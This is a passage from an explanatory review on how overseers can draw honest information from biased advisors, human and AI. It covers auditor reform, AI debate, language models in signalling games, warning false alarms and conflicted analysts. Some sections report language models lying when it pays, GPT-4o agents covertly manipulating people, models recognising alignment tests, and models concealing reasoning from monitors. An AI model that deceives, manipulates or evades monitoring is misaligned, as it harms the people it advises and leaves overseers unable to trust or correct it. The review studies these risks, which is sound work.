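| Random guess | 25% |
| One advisor | 39% |
| Two advisors, each recommending a square | 48% |
| Two advisors, one reporting only the column and the other only the row | 84% |

When advisors could recommend any square, they sometimes recommended the one they wanted. Overseers could have removed the incentive to do this by ignoring the part of each recommendation on which that advisor was unreliable, but they often acted on the whole recommendation, which gave advisors a reason to keep trying. Limiting each advisor to one question removed the advisor's temptation to push for a preferred square and the overseer's temptation to follow unreliable advice.

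Lai and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that each advisor agreed with the overseer about the column or the row, whatever the other advisor said. With these payoffs, the overseer chose correctly 73% of the time even when advisors could recommend any square, compared with 45% with a single advisor. Two biased advisors are therefore most useful when neither has to trust the other to be honest.

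Performance fell sharply when the advisors could contradict each other. In a version without the lower right square, one advisor could say "right" while the other said "down". The overseer then knew that someone had lied, but not who. In theory, both advisors stay honest only if the overseer usually responds by choosing the upper left square, the opposite of what both said, but the overseers in the experiment didn't do this. On a stricter measure that also required truthful messages, the success rate fell from 84% to 50%.

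In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's idea in a richer setting, where the truth in each dimension of the decision was a point on a circle. Overseers usually learned only part of the truth, and learned all of it only in particular cases. Advisors exaggerated, and overseers relied on rules of thumb that weren't always sensible.

An earlier version of the paper, *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, traces much of the loss to the overseers. The advisors' messages together contained nearly all the information needed, and overseers used it well when they could tell in advance which advisor to trust. But when they had to combine what both advisors said about different dimensions, they tended to treat each dimension separately and missed much of the information.

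### Debate between AI advisors

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to oversee AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI advisors argue for opposing answers while a human judges. They hoped a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone would recognize it when the opposing advisor pointed it out. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

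The early results were encouraging when debaters could quote evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judges saw verified quotations as well as arguments.

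In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the researchers chose at random which answer the consultant had to defend. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

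Human judges may also bring strong opinions to a debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate made their judgements more accurate than consultancy did. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views, although sceptics also improved.

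In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods of helping people check an AI system's answers gave no overall advantage. The participants knew that the system was usually, but not always, right. In one experiment, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In another, people who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was false. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more favourable results and found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AI systems improve.

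The experiments with human advisors help explain when debate should work. Robertson's second advisor was useful because it was well informed and the overseer knew it was unbiased. A judge in a debate knows only that at least one side is defending a false answer. If the judge can check quotations, a false one shows which side is lying, but otherwise the judge is in much the same position as the overseer who heard "right" and "down".

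Debate also can't supply a fact that neither side knows. Two copies of the same AI system may have the same gaps and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence, and a debate between them may miss the real problem. They may also share a hidden aim, and then assigning them opposite sides doesn't guarantee that their interests conflict. This is a version of Krishna and Morgan's result that a second expert is no help if both are biased in the same direction.

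### Changing who pays and checks the advisor

The strongest test outside the laboratory is a two-year trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The trial involved the state regulator and 473 industrial plants that the law required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. A plant could choose a lenient auditor, so auditors who wanted more business had a reason to report that their clients met the legal limits.

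The system was close to the babbling that theory predicts. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level, and the regulator gave little weight to the reports, which it considered unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant properly would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors could already lose their licence for dishonesty and could work for the same plant only for a limited time, but these rules hadn't solved the problem.

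The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without telling the plant in advance.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

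Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest reporting might have had much less effect if the regulator had been unwilling to act on it.

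Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but it came from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

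A similar system could work for tests of what an AI model can do, because an independent team can repeat them. It would be harder to use for a warning that a future system might cause a catastrophe, since nobody can measure that risk again a week later. The overseer would also need people to repeat the tests who are as skilled as the auditors and don't depend on the company for work or access.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

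The Gujarat reform has the strongest evidence. The trial was large and randomized, the participants had real money at stake, the reports improved, and pollution fell. The main weakness is that an overseer who copies only one or two parts of the reform can't be confident of the same result.

The next remedy is to consult a well-informed advisor with no stake in the decision. This had a large effect in Robertson's experiment, and Vespa and Wilson's overseers also did best when they knew whom to trust. But finding such an advisor is often the hardest part. If all the experts are biased, the overseer can ask each one only about matters on which that expert's interests agree with the overseer's. Lai and colleagues found a large benefit from this, though in a simple game where the researchers had arranged the interests in advance.

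The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues and the debates with checked quotations both support demanding verifiable evidence. Debate without such evidence has had more mixed results. Penalties for bad advice look promising when combined with disclosure, but the direct evidence comes from one small experiment with an unusually reliable way of identifying bad advice.

Experiments have tested disclosure alone more than most of these remedies, and the results are the least encouraging. Disclosure sometimes makes advisors exaggerate more, and overseers rarely correct enough for the bias. An overseer should still want to know about conflicts of interest, mainly to decide whose advice to seek and which claims to check.

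## Experiments with AI advisors

Human advisors reveal more than theory predicts, but language models may not share the habits that make people do so. Several research groups have had language models play the advisor, and others have studied how people respond to AI advice.

### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. In each trial, a model saw a true value between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rules, and sent one short message. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts told the model to maximize its own payoff, others stressed honesty, and others did neither. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from later variations.

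The overseer was a statistical program. It learned how a model's messages related to the true values from some of the messages, then estimated the value behind each remaining one. The information scores below run from 0, when messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they reveal the true value to within a twentieth of the scale. The scores exclude Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages. The advisor's losses are theoretical.

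| Bias | Information the models revealed | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Advisor's loss if the overseer learns the truth | Advisor's loss in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

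The models revealed 1.8 times as much as the equilibrium allows at a bias of 0.01, and 4.5 times as much at 0.12. They revealed less as the bias grew, but the decline was much smaller than theory predicts.

The models generally reported the true value plus their own bias instead of sorting the values into intervals, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Many of Hsieh and Wang's human advisors exaggerated in the same way, but the models did it far more consistently. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the models to maximize their payoff.

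An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The program did much the same by learning from earlier messages. With a bias of 0.12, its average squared error was typically about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Even an overseer who believed every report would have done better than in equilibrium, since it would have been wrong by only about 0.12, for a squared error of 0.0144.

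Outside the laboratory, an overseer may be unable to make this correction. It would need to know the AI's bias or have a record of similar reports that it later found to be true or false, and few such records exist for rare disasters. The biases in the study were also modest, since Minozzi and Woon's human advisors had biases equivalent to 0.2 and 0.4 on this scale.

### Why the models did not use intervals

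Some of the models could work out the equilibrium. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one variation, the researchers told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models never did.

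Without this hint, even the reasoning models didn't play the equilibrium. They understood the game, since they correctly answered 41 of 45 questions about what each player wanted.

The hint may make the models look more capable than they are. The formula for the boundaries is well known and probably in their training data, so they may have recalled it instead of deriving it. The researchers also told the models to use two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored this and gave an interval from the true equilibrium, in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did this in at most 2% of its messages and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5 may have been working out the equilibrium earlier, or it may have just produced however many intervals the researchers specified.

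Using intervals would also have been a poor choice. As the table shows, the advisor loses more in the equilibrium than if the overseer learns the truth. In theory, the advisor can't keep telling the truth because it gains by exaggerating more than the overseer expects. But the program learned from each model's own messages, so no constant exaggeration could have fooled it, and vague messages would only have added errors. The hint left the model worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons.

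Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague benefited them. The results also don't show that the models revealed the truth because doing so benefited them. The models may tend to repeat the figures they were given.

The researchers' first analysis of the hint experiment was badly wrong because their program extracted only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program detected only two intervals and gave the messages an information score of 0.17. When the researchers analyzed each kind of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium score.

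The researchers found this mistake by searching the raw messages for correct intervals; no check inside the original program could have exposed it. An overseer who uses software to interpret an AI's warnings could make the same kind of error and conclude that precise messages mean nothing.

### Models that mislead when it pays

Language models behave differently in games where they gain from the other player's loss. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose A or B and wrote a message to the other player, who then chose. The model could gain by misleading the other player about its choice, but the instructions never mentioned deception.

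Each model played this game and each of four variations 144 times, and every model sometimes misstated its choice. Eleven of the 18 did so significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a version where every payoff was zero. Eleven also did so more often when their message came before the other player's choice than when it came too late to influence it. These models were therefore responding at least partly to the usefulness of the lie. Only four models misstated their choices significantly less often in a cooperative game, so the evidence from that comparison is weaker.

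In Matching Pennies, models misstated their choice at most about 50% of the time. At that rate, a message carries no information about the choice, which is the babbling that theory predicts when interests are completely opposed. Most models lied less often, so an attentive opponent could have learned something from their messages.

Models that scored higher on reasoning tests tended to adjust their lying more to the situation, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of the six comparisons. Two reasoning models also misled more than closely related models without the extra reasoning training. As Taylor and Bergen acknowledge, these are only correlations, and the models also differed in other parts of their training. All 18 models are old by late-2026 standards.

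A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in eight models. It stopped GPT-4 Turbo from lying altogether, but Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often. An overseer who tells an AI advisor to be honest would therefore need to check whether the instruction worked.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer game with 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Each agent managed industry and military forces for up to 40 turns, and everyone lost if they exhausted a shared biosphere. In most versions, agents could tell their neighbours each turn whether they would attack next turn, and whom. Of these declarations, 44% were false when nobody had told the agents they could lie, and 65% were false when the agents had explicit permission.

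The 44% may overstate deliberate lying, because the researchers counted every mismatch between declaration and action as a lie, even though an agent could have announced an attack sincerely and then changed its mind. The increase with permission is better evidence that the model was willing to misstate its plans on purpose.

In most false declarations, the agent threatened an attack and then either didn't carry it out (a bluff) or attacked someone else (a diversion). Attacks after a promise of peace made up only about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations. Neighbours therefore received many more false alarms (bluffs) than false reassurances (broken promises of peace). Promises of peace may still have been unreliable, since the agents may have made very few of them.

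The researchers also tested whether it helped to show agents their neighbours' record of truthfulness, or how much of the biosphere was left.

| Change to the game | Share of declarations that were false | Kind of false declaration | Share of the biosphere left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to lie | Rose from 44% to 65% | Diversions rose from 17% to 34% of declarations | Rose from 40% to 46% without records of truthfulness, and from 54% to 61% with them |
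| Records of neighbours' truthfulness | Almost unchanged | Fewer broken promises of peace | Rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it |
| Disclosure of the remaining biosphere | Almost unchanged, at 65% to 70% | More bluffs and fewer diversions | Fell from 73% to 57% when the starting stock was large |

The records improved the outcome, and the share of games in which the biosphere ran out fell from 13% to zero. Agents did not become more honest overall, but they may have used the records to decide which declarations to ignore.

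Bhandary and colleagues write in their abstract that information about the biosphere reduced its depletion, but in their detailed results it increased depletion when the starting stock was large. They suggest that agents became less careful once they knew plenty was left. When the starting stock was small, the biosphere ran out in every game, with or without disclosure. These comparisons used only five games per condition. They also tested disclosure of a fact about the world, so they don't show how an AI would respond to a rule requiring it to disclose its own interests.

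The three studies are consistent with language models being honest until they can gain by lying, but they don't establish this, because they used different models and asked them to report different things. The models in Crawford and Sobel's game reported a number they could see, while those in the other games described their own choices or plans. A fairer test would give the same model the same facts to report and change only whether it could gain by misleading the overseer.

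### How people respond to biased AI advice

An overseer may not notice that an AI advisor has a hidden aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI agent for at least ten turns.

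All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent had instructions to help the participant, while a manipulative one secretly aimed to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. A second manipulative agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. All the agents also received information about the participant's personality.

In the emotional decisions, participants moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the neutral one. These figures include moves from one harmful option to another. In the financial decisions, the figure was about 60% with either manipulative agent. An earlier version of the paper gives the neutral agent's figure for these decisions as 36% in the abstract and 28% in the results.

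The abstract of the December 2025 revision gives odds ratios instead of the percentages. These compare the odds of a bad outcome with a manipulative agent to the odds with the neutral one, and they are 5.2 and 8.0 for the financial decisions and 5.5 and 5.7 for the emotional ones. The effect is therefore large whichever percentage is correct, although the abstract calls the findings preliminary and notes that the stakes were low.

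Few participants reported noticing the manipulation. In the financial group, 13% of those with the simpler manipulative agent and 29% of those whose agent had the list of techniques mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Nobody with the neutral agent did, so suspicion was a good sign of manipulation when participants mentioned it. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Even so, 79% of the financial participants whose agent had the list of techniques described it as helpful.

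The experiment shows how much influence a hostile AI advisor could have, but not how common such advisors are, because the researchers told the agents to manipulate people. The participants also had no money of their own at stake, and because the products had no brand names, participants had little information about them beyond short descriptions and the AI's advice. A government official with independent experts might be harder to mislead.

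Greubel, Guhling and Herweg found a similar danger in an investment experiment. According to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), biased AI recommendations can steer people away from the best option, even those who would have decided very well on their own. Herweg argues that telling customers they are dealing with an AI is not enough, because the system's objectives and the economic interests behind it are what matter.

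But trust in an AI advisor doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The study's 572 participants included the human advisors.

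People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. They also found it more inclined to agree with them, and an analysis of the conversations showed that it endorsed their plans 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisors. People who thought their advisor agreed with them more tended to see it as less manipulative. An advisor with a hidden aim could therefore use agreement to win trust before steering someone's decision.

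Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10. The AI had no interest in the outcome, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. The result shows that people can rate an advisor highly without acting differently, so an overseer's stated trust in an AI is a poor measure of the AI's influence.

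### Whether an AI's test record predicts its conduct

The donation experiment also showed how much an AI's answers can depend on how people ask. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it recommended an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors. Anyone relying on the direct questions would have badly misjudged the advice it gave in conversation, even though the AI had no reason to deceive anyone.

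The problem is harder if an AI can recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines powerful models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

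This could greatly weaken an overseer's evidence. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. The overseer could normally be 95% confident that the model's rate of misconduct was below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, the overseer might trust only the other 40, and could then be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 7%. Even that figure may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some of those 40 without mentioning it.

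A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently because of it. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its good conduct in tests may well carry over. A model that can tell tests from real decisions is a greater worry, because it could behave well until it had more to gain from lying, like the enemy in Sobel's model. The experiments with AI advisors share this limitation, since the models may be able to recognize them as tests. The benchmark's neutral prompt, for example, states that the model is playing a communication game.

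An overseer could try to learn a model's motives from the reasoning many models write before they answer. If a model wrote that it was adding 0.12 to an estimate to get more precaution, the overseer could subtract that amount. Reading this reasoning is one way to monitor AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

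Reading an advisor's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. AISI found that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when told to. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives an example from mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Adding a bias to an estimate is far easier than solving such problems, so a model could do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

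In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, dishonesty may not be obvious. In the Matching Pennies study, Taylor and Bergen found that four reasoning models wrote more before sending a misleading message than before an honest one. But the evidence was mixed on whether they also used more words such as "trick" or "mislead", so a search for suspicious words could miss many lies.

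An overseer should therefore be slow to raise its probability that an AI is aligned when the AI passes tests or its written reasoning looks innocent. The overseer can learn more by checking a random sample of the AI's reports in ordinary use, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, provided the AI can't predict which reports the overseer will check.

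## Field records and surveys: false alarms, conflicted forecasters and reluctance to warn

An overseer who checks an advisor's reports in ordinary use builds up a record of warnings and outcomes. Weather services already have long records like this. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters gain little from needless warnings, so the records show how people respond to warnings that are honest but often wrong.

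### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect is large, but the evidence for it is indirect. Casualty figures don't show who heard a warning and ignored it, and areas where forecasters make more mistakes may be more dangerous for other reasons.

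For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. Where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken some protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people had little idea what the ratio was. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although the actual ratio in most areas was above 50%.

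This result is weaker than the number of households suggests, because they came from only 17 counties and everyone in a county shared the same ratio and the same storm. The ratio also covered the year of the storm, so a threatening storm that died down could have both raised the county's ratio and given people less reason to shelter.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern states, who guessed that 39% of their local warnings were false. The true ratio averaged about 87% and didn't predict whether people had taken action after a warning. Their published figures imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most 6%, well short of the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

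Even people who believe a warning may fail to shelter. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go.

Forecasters who try to reduce false alarms usually miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the national false-alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. If each correct warning covers one tornado, false alarms per 100 tornadoes fell from about 203 to 135, and missed tornadoes rose from 25 to 42. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that such a trade saves no lives overall, because false alarms and short notice do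 about equal harm.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms in a controlled experiment at the University of Washington. Students played managers of a road maintenance company, deciding on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

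A computer advised the students to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group. Half of the groups also saw the probability. The last two columns of the table show the average cost of the students' decisions, given the true probabilities.

| Computer advised salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
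|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received the most cautious advice without the probability lost an average of $1,084, the same as students who received a temperature forecast and no advice. They would have lost an average of $963 if they had followed the advice every night, but they ignored much of it. Their trust in the forecasts was also lowest in this condition, though the differences were small.

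In this experiment, raising the threshold for advice from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to students' decisions, trust or compliance, although Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could win back trust by warning less often. Stating the probability worked better, removing about 45% of the avoidable cost among students whose advice used the correct 20% threshold.

Researchers have cited this experiment both for and against a cry-wolf effect. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn called it the first controlled evidence of the effect in weather decisions, although they found the effect moderate. Lim and colleagues count it as evidence against the effect, because fewer false alarms didn't significantly increase compliance. Both descriptions are fair, because the harm came mainly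 from the most excessive warnings, and a moderate reduction from the correct level achieved little.

### Why the estimates differ

The students learned every morning whether the road had frozen, but as Trainor and colleagues point out, nobody tells the public that a tornado warning was false. A family that sheltered while a tornado passed ten miles away may not count the warning as false. People are unlikely to lose trust because of errors they don't notice, so it is odd that the county false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour in the telephone survey. This is a reason to suspect that something else about those counties was responsible.

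The burden of responding also differs. Half an hour in a basement is a small burden compared with the danger, so people can reasonably tolerate many false alarms, whereas each unnecessary salting visibly reduced the students' balance. LeClerc notes that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane leave again for the next. The field studies also compare places that differ in housing, climate and local forecasters, and statistical controls may not remove all of these differences.

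False alarms probably do reduce the response to later warnings, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the effect outside the laboratory. Missed events do harm too. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) in which people bought less protection after using forecasts prone to false alarms. When forecasts were prone to misses, people bought more protection whatever the forecast said, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety.

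### What a run of false alarms says about honesty

In the telephone survey, 35% of people defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause, and some of them called it a lie. But if the danger was always unlikely, the fact that it didn't happen is little reason to stop believing the advisor, as Woods argued in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022).

Suppose an advisor warns of ten separate dangers and gives each a probability of 5%. If the advisor is honest and well calibrated, the chance that none of the ten disasters happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the advisor is an alarmist who invents dangers, the chance is 100%. Ten warnings without a disaster therefore favour the alarmist explanation by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The table assumes the overseer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the advisor was an alarmist.

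| Probability the advisor stated each time | Chance that an honest advisor's ten warnings all come to nothing | Overseer's suspicion after ten such warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 11% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

After 59 uneventful warnings at 5%, the alarmist is 20 times as likely as the honest advisor to produce the record, but at 50% this takes only five. A warning without a probability can't be scored this way, so critics who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf need to establish what probabilities the advocates gave. Even with stated probabilities, an alarmist who always says 5% can go undetected for years. The record is also less informative if the warnings all concern the same danger, because their outcomes are then linked.

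False alarms matter much more when the warning is categorical. Carnation, Washington, is a small town below a dam. In July 2020, a maintenance crew accidentally set off the warning system, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed within four years, and the mayor told Nautilus that nobody joined him at the evacuation site any more. Even if the dam were likely to fail once in 1,000 years, a siren that goes off by mistake twice a year would be right about once in 2,000 times. The residents have good reason to doubt the siren even though they have no reason to think that anyone lied to them.

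### Analysts and credit ratings

Stock analysts make honest mistakes too, but many also work for banks that want business from the companies they assess. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) found that in mid-2000 about 74% of US analysts' recommendations were to buy and only 2% were to sell. A recommendation this common gives investors little information. If half of all stocks deserved a "buy" and all of those got one, then 48% of the other stocks got one too. A "buy" would then be only about twice as likely for a deserving stock as for an undeserving one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The rare "sell" could be far more informative. Barber and colleagues also found that downgrades were more useful to investors when they came from the brokers who recommended buying most often.

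Some investors allow for analysts' bias. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, used trade size on the New York Stock Exchange to separate large investors from small ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted the advice even more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares (managed their sale to the public). Small investors took the recommendations literally, buying after either kind of "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

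The experienced investors' trading didn't fully correct prices for everyone else. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) studied companies that had recently gone public. The stocks recommended by the underwriter's own analysts did worse afterwards than those recommended by other analysts, so investors had paid too much for them.

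Credit-rating agencies have a more direct conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, by which time Moody's was already charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, and the gap disappeared once it charged issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

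The bias was severe in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the complex securities that banks built from other debts before the 2008 financial crisis. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) found that 91% of CDOs rated AAA, the top grade, met only the agency's own standard for the next grade down. Investors in mortgage-backed securities seem to have seen part of the problem. He, Qian and Strahan's *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012) found that investors demanded higher yields from large issuers, whose business mattered most to the agencies, than from small issuers with the same rating. But Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) found that prices helped to predict later losses only for securities rated below AAA, so buyers of the supposedly safest securities apparently relied on the rating alone.

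Selection biases all these records. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tend to take up companies they like and drop those they don't. Published recommendations would then look too favourable even if every one were sincere. A company may also choose a bank as its underwriter because the bank's analyst already admires the company. Issuers can ask several rating agencies for an opinion and publish the best. If three honest agencies' ratings differ only by chance, the highest will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high.

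The change at Standard & Poor's avoids much of this problem because both agencies rated the same bonds before and after it. But it is a single case, without the random assignment that made the trial with Gujarat's pollution auditors so convincing. An AI developer could shop for a lenient safety evaluator as bond issuers shop for ratings, so an overseer needs to know which evaluators the developer turned down.

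### Experts who keep quiet

The records are also selective because they leave out warnings that nobody gave. Across ten studies with 5,342 people, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (*Crying wolf*, 2024) found that many are reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Their concern about blame fell from 4.12 to 2.90 with anonymity.

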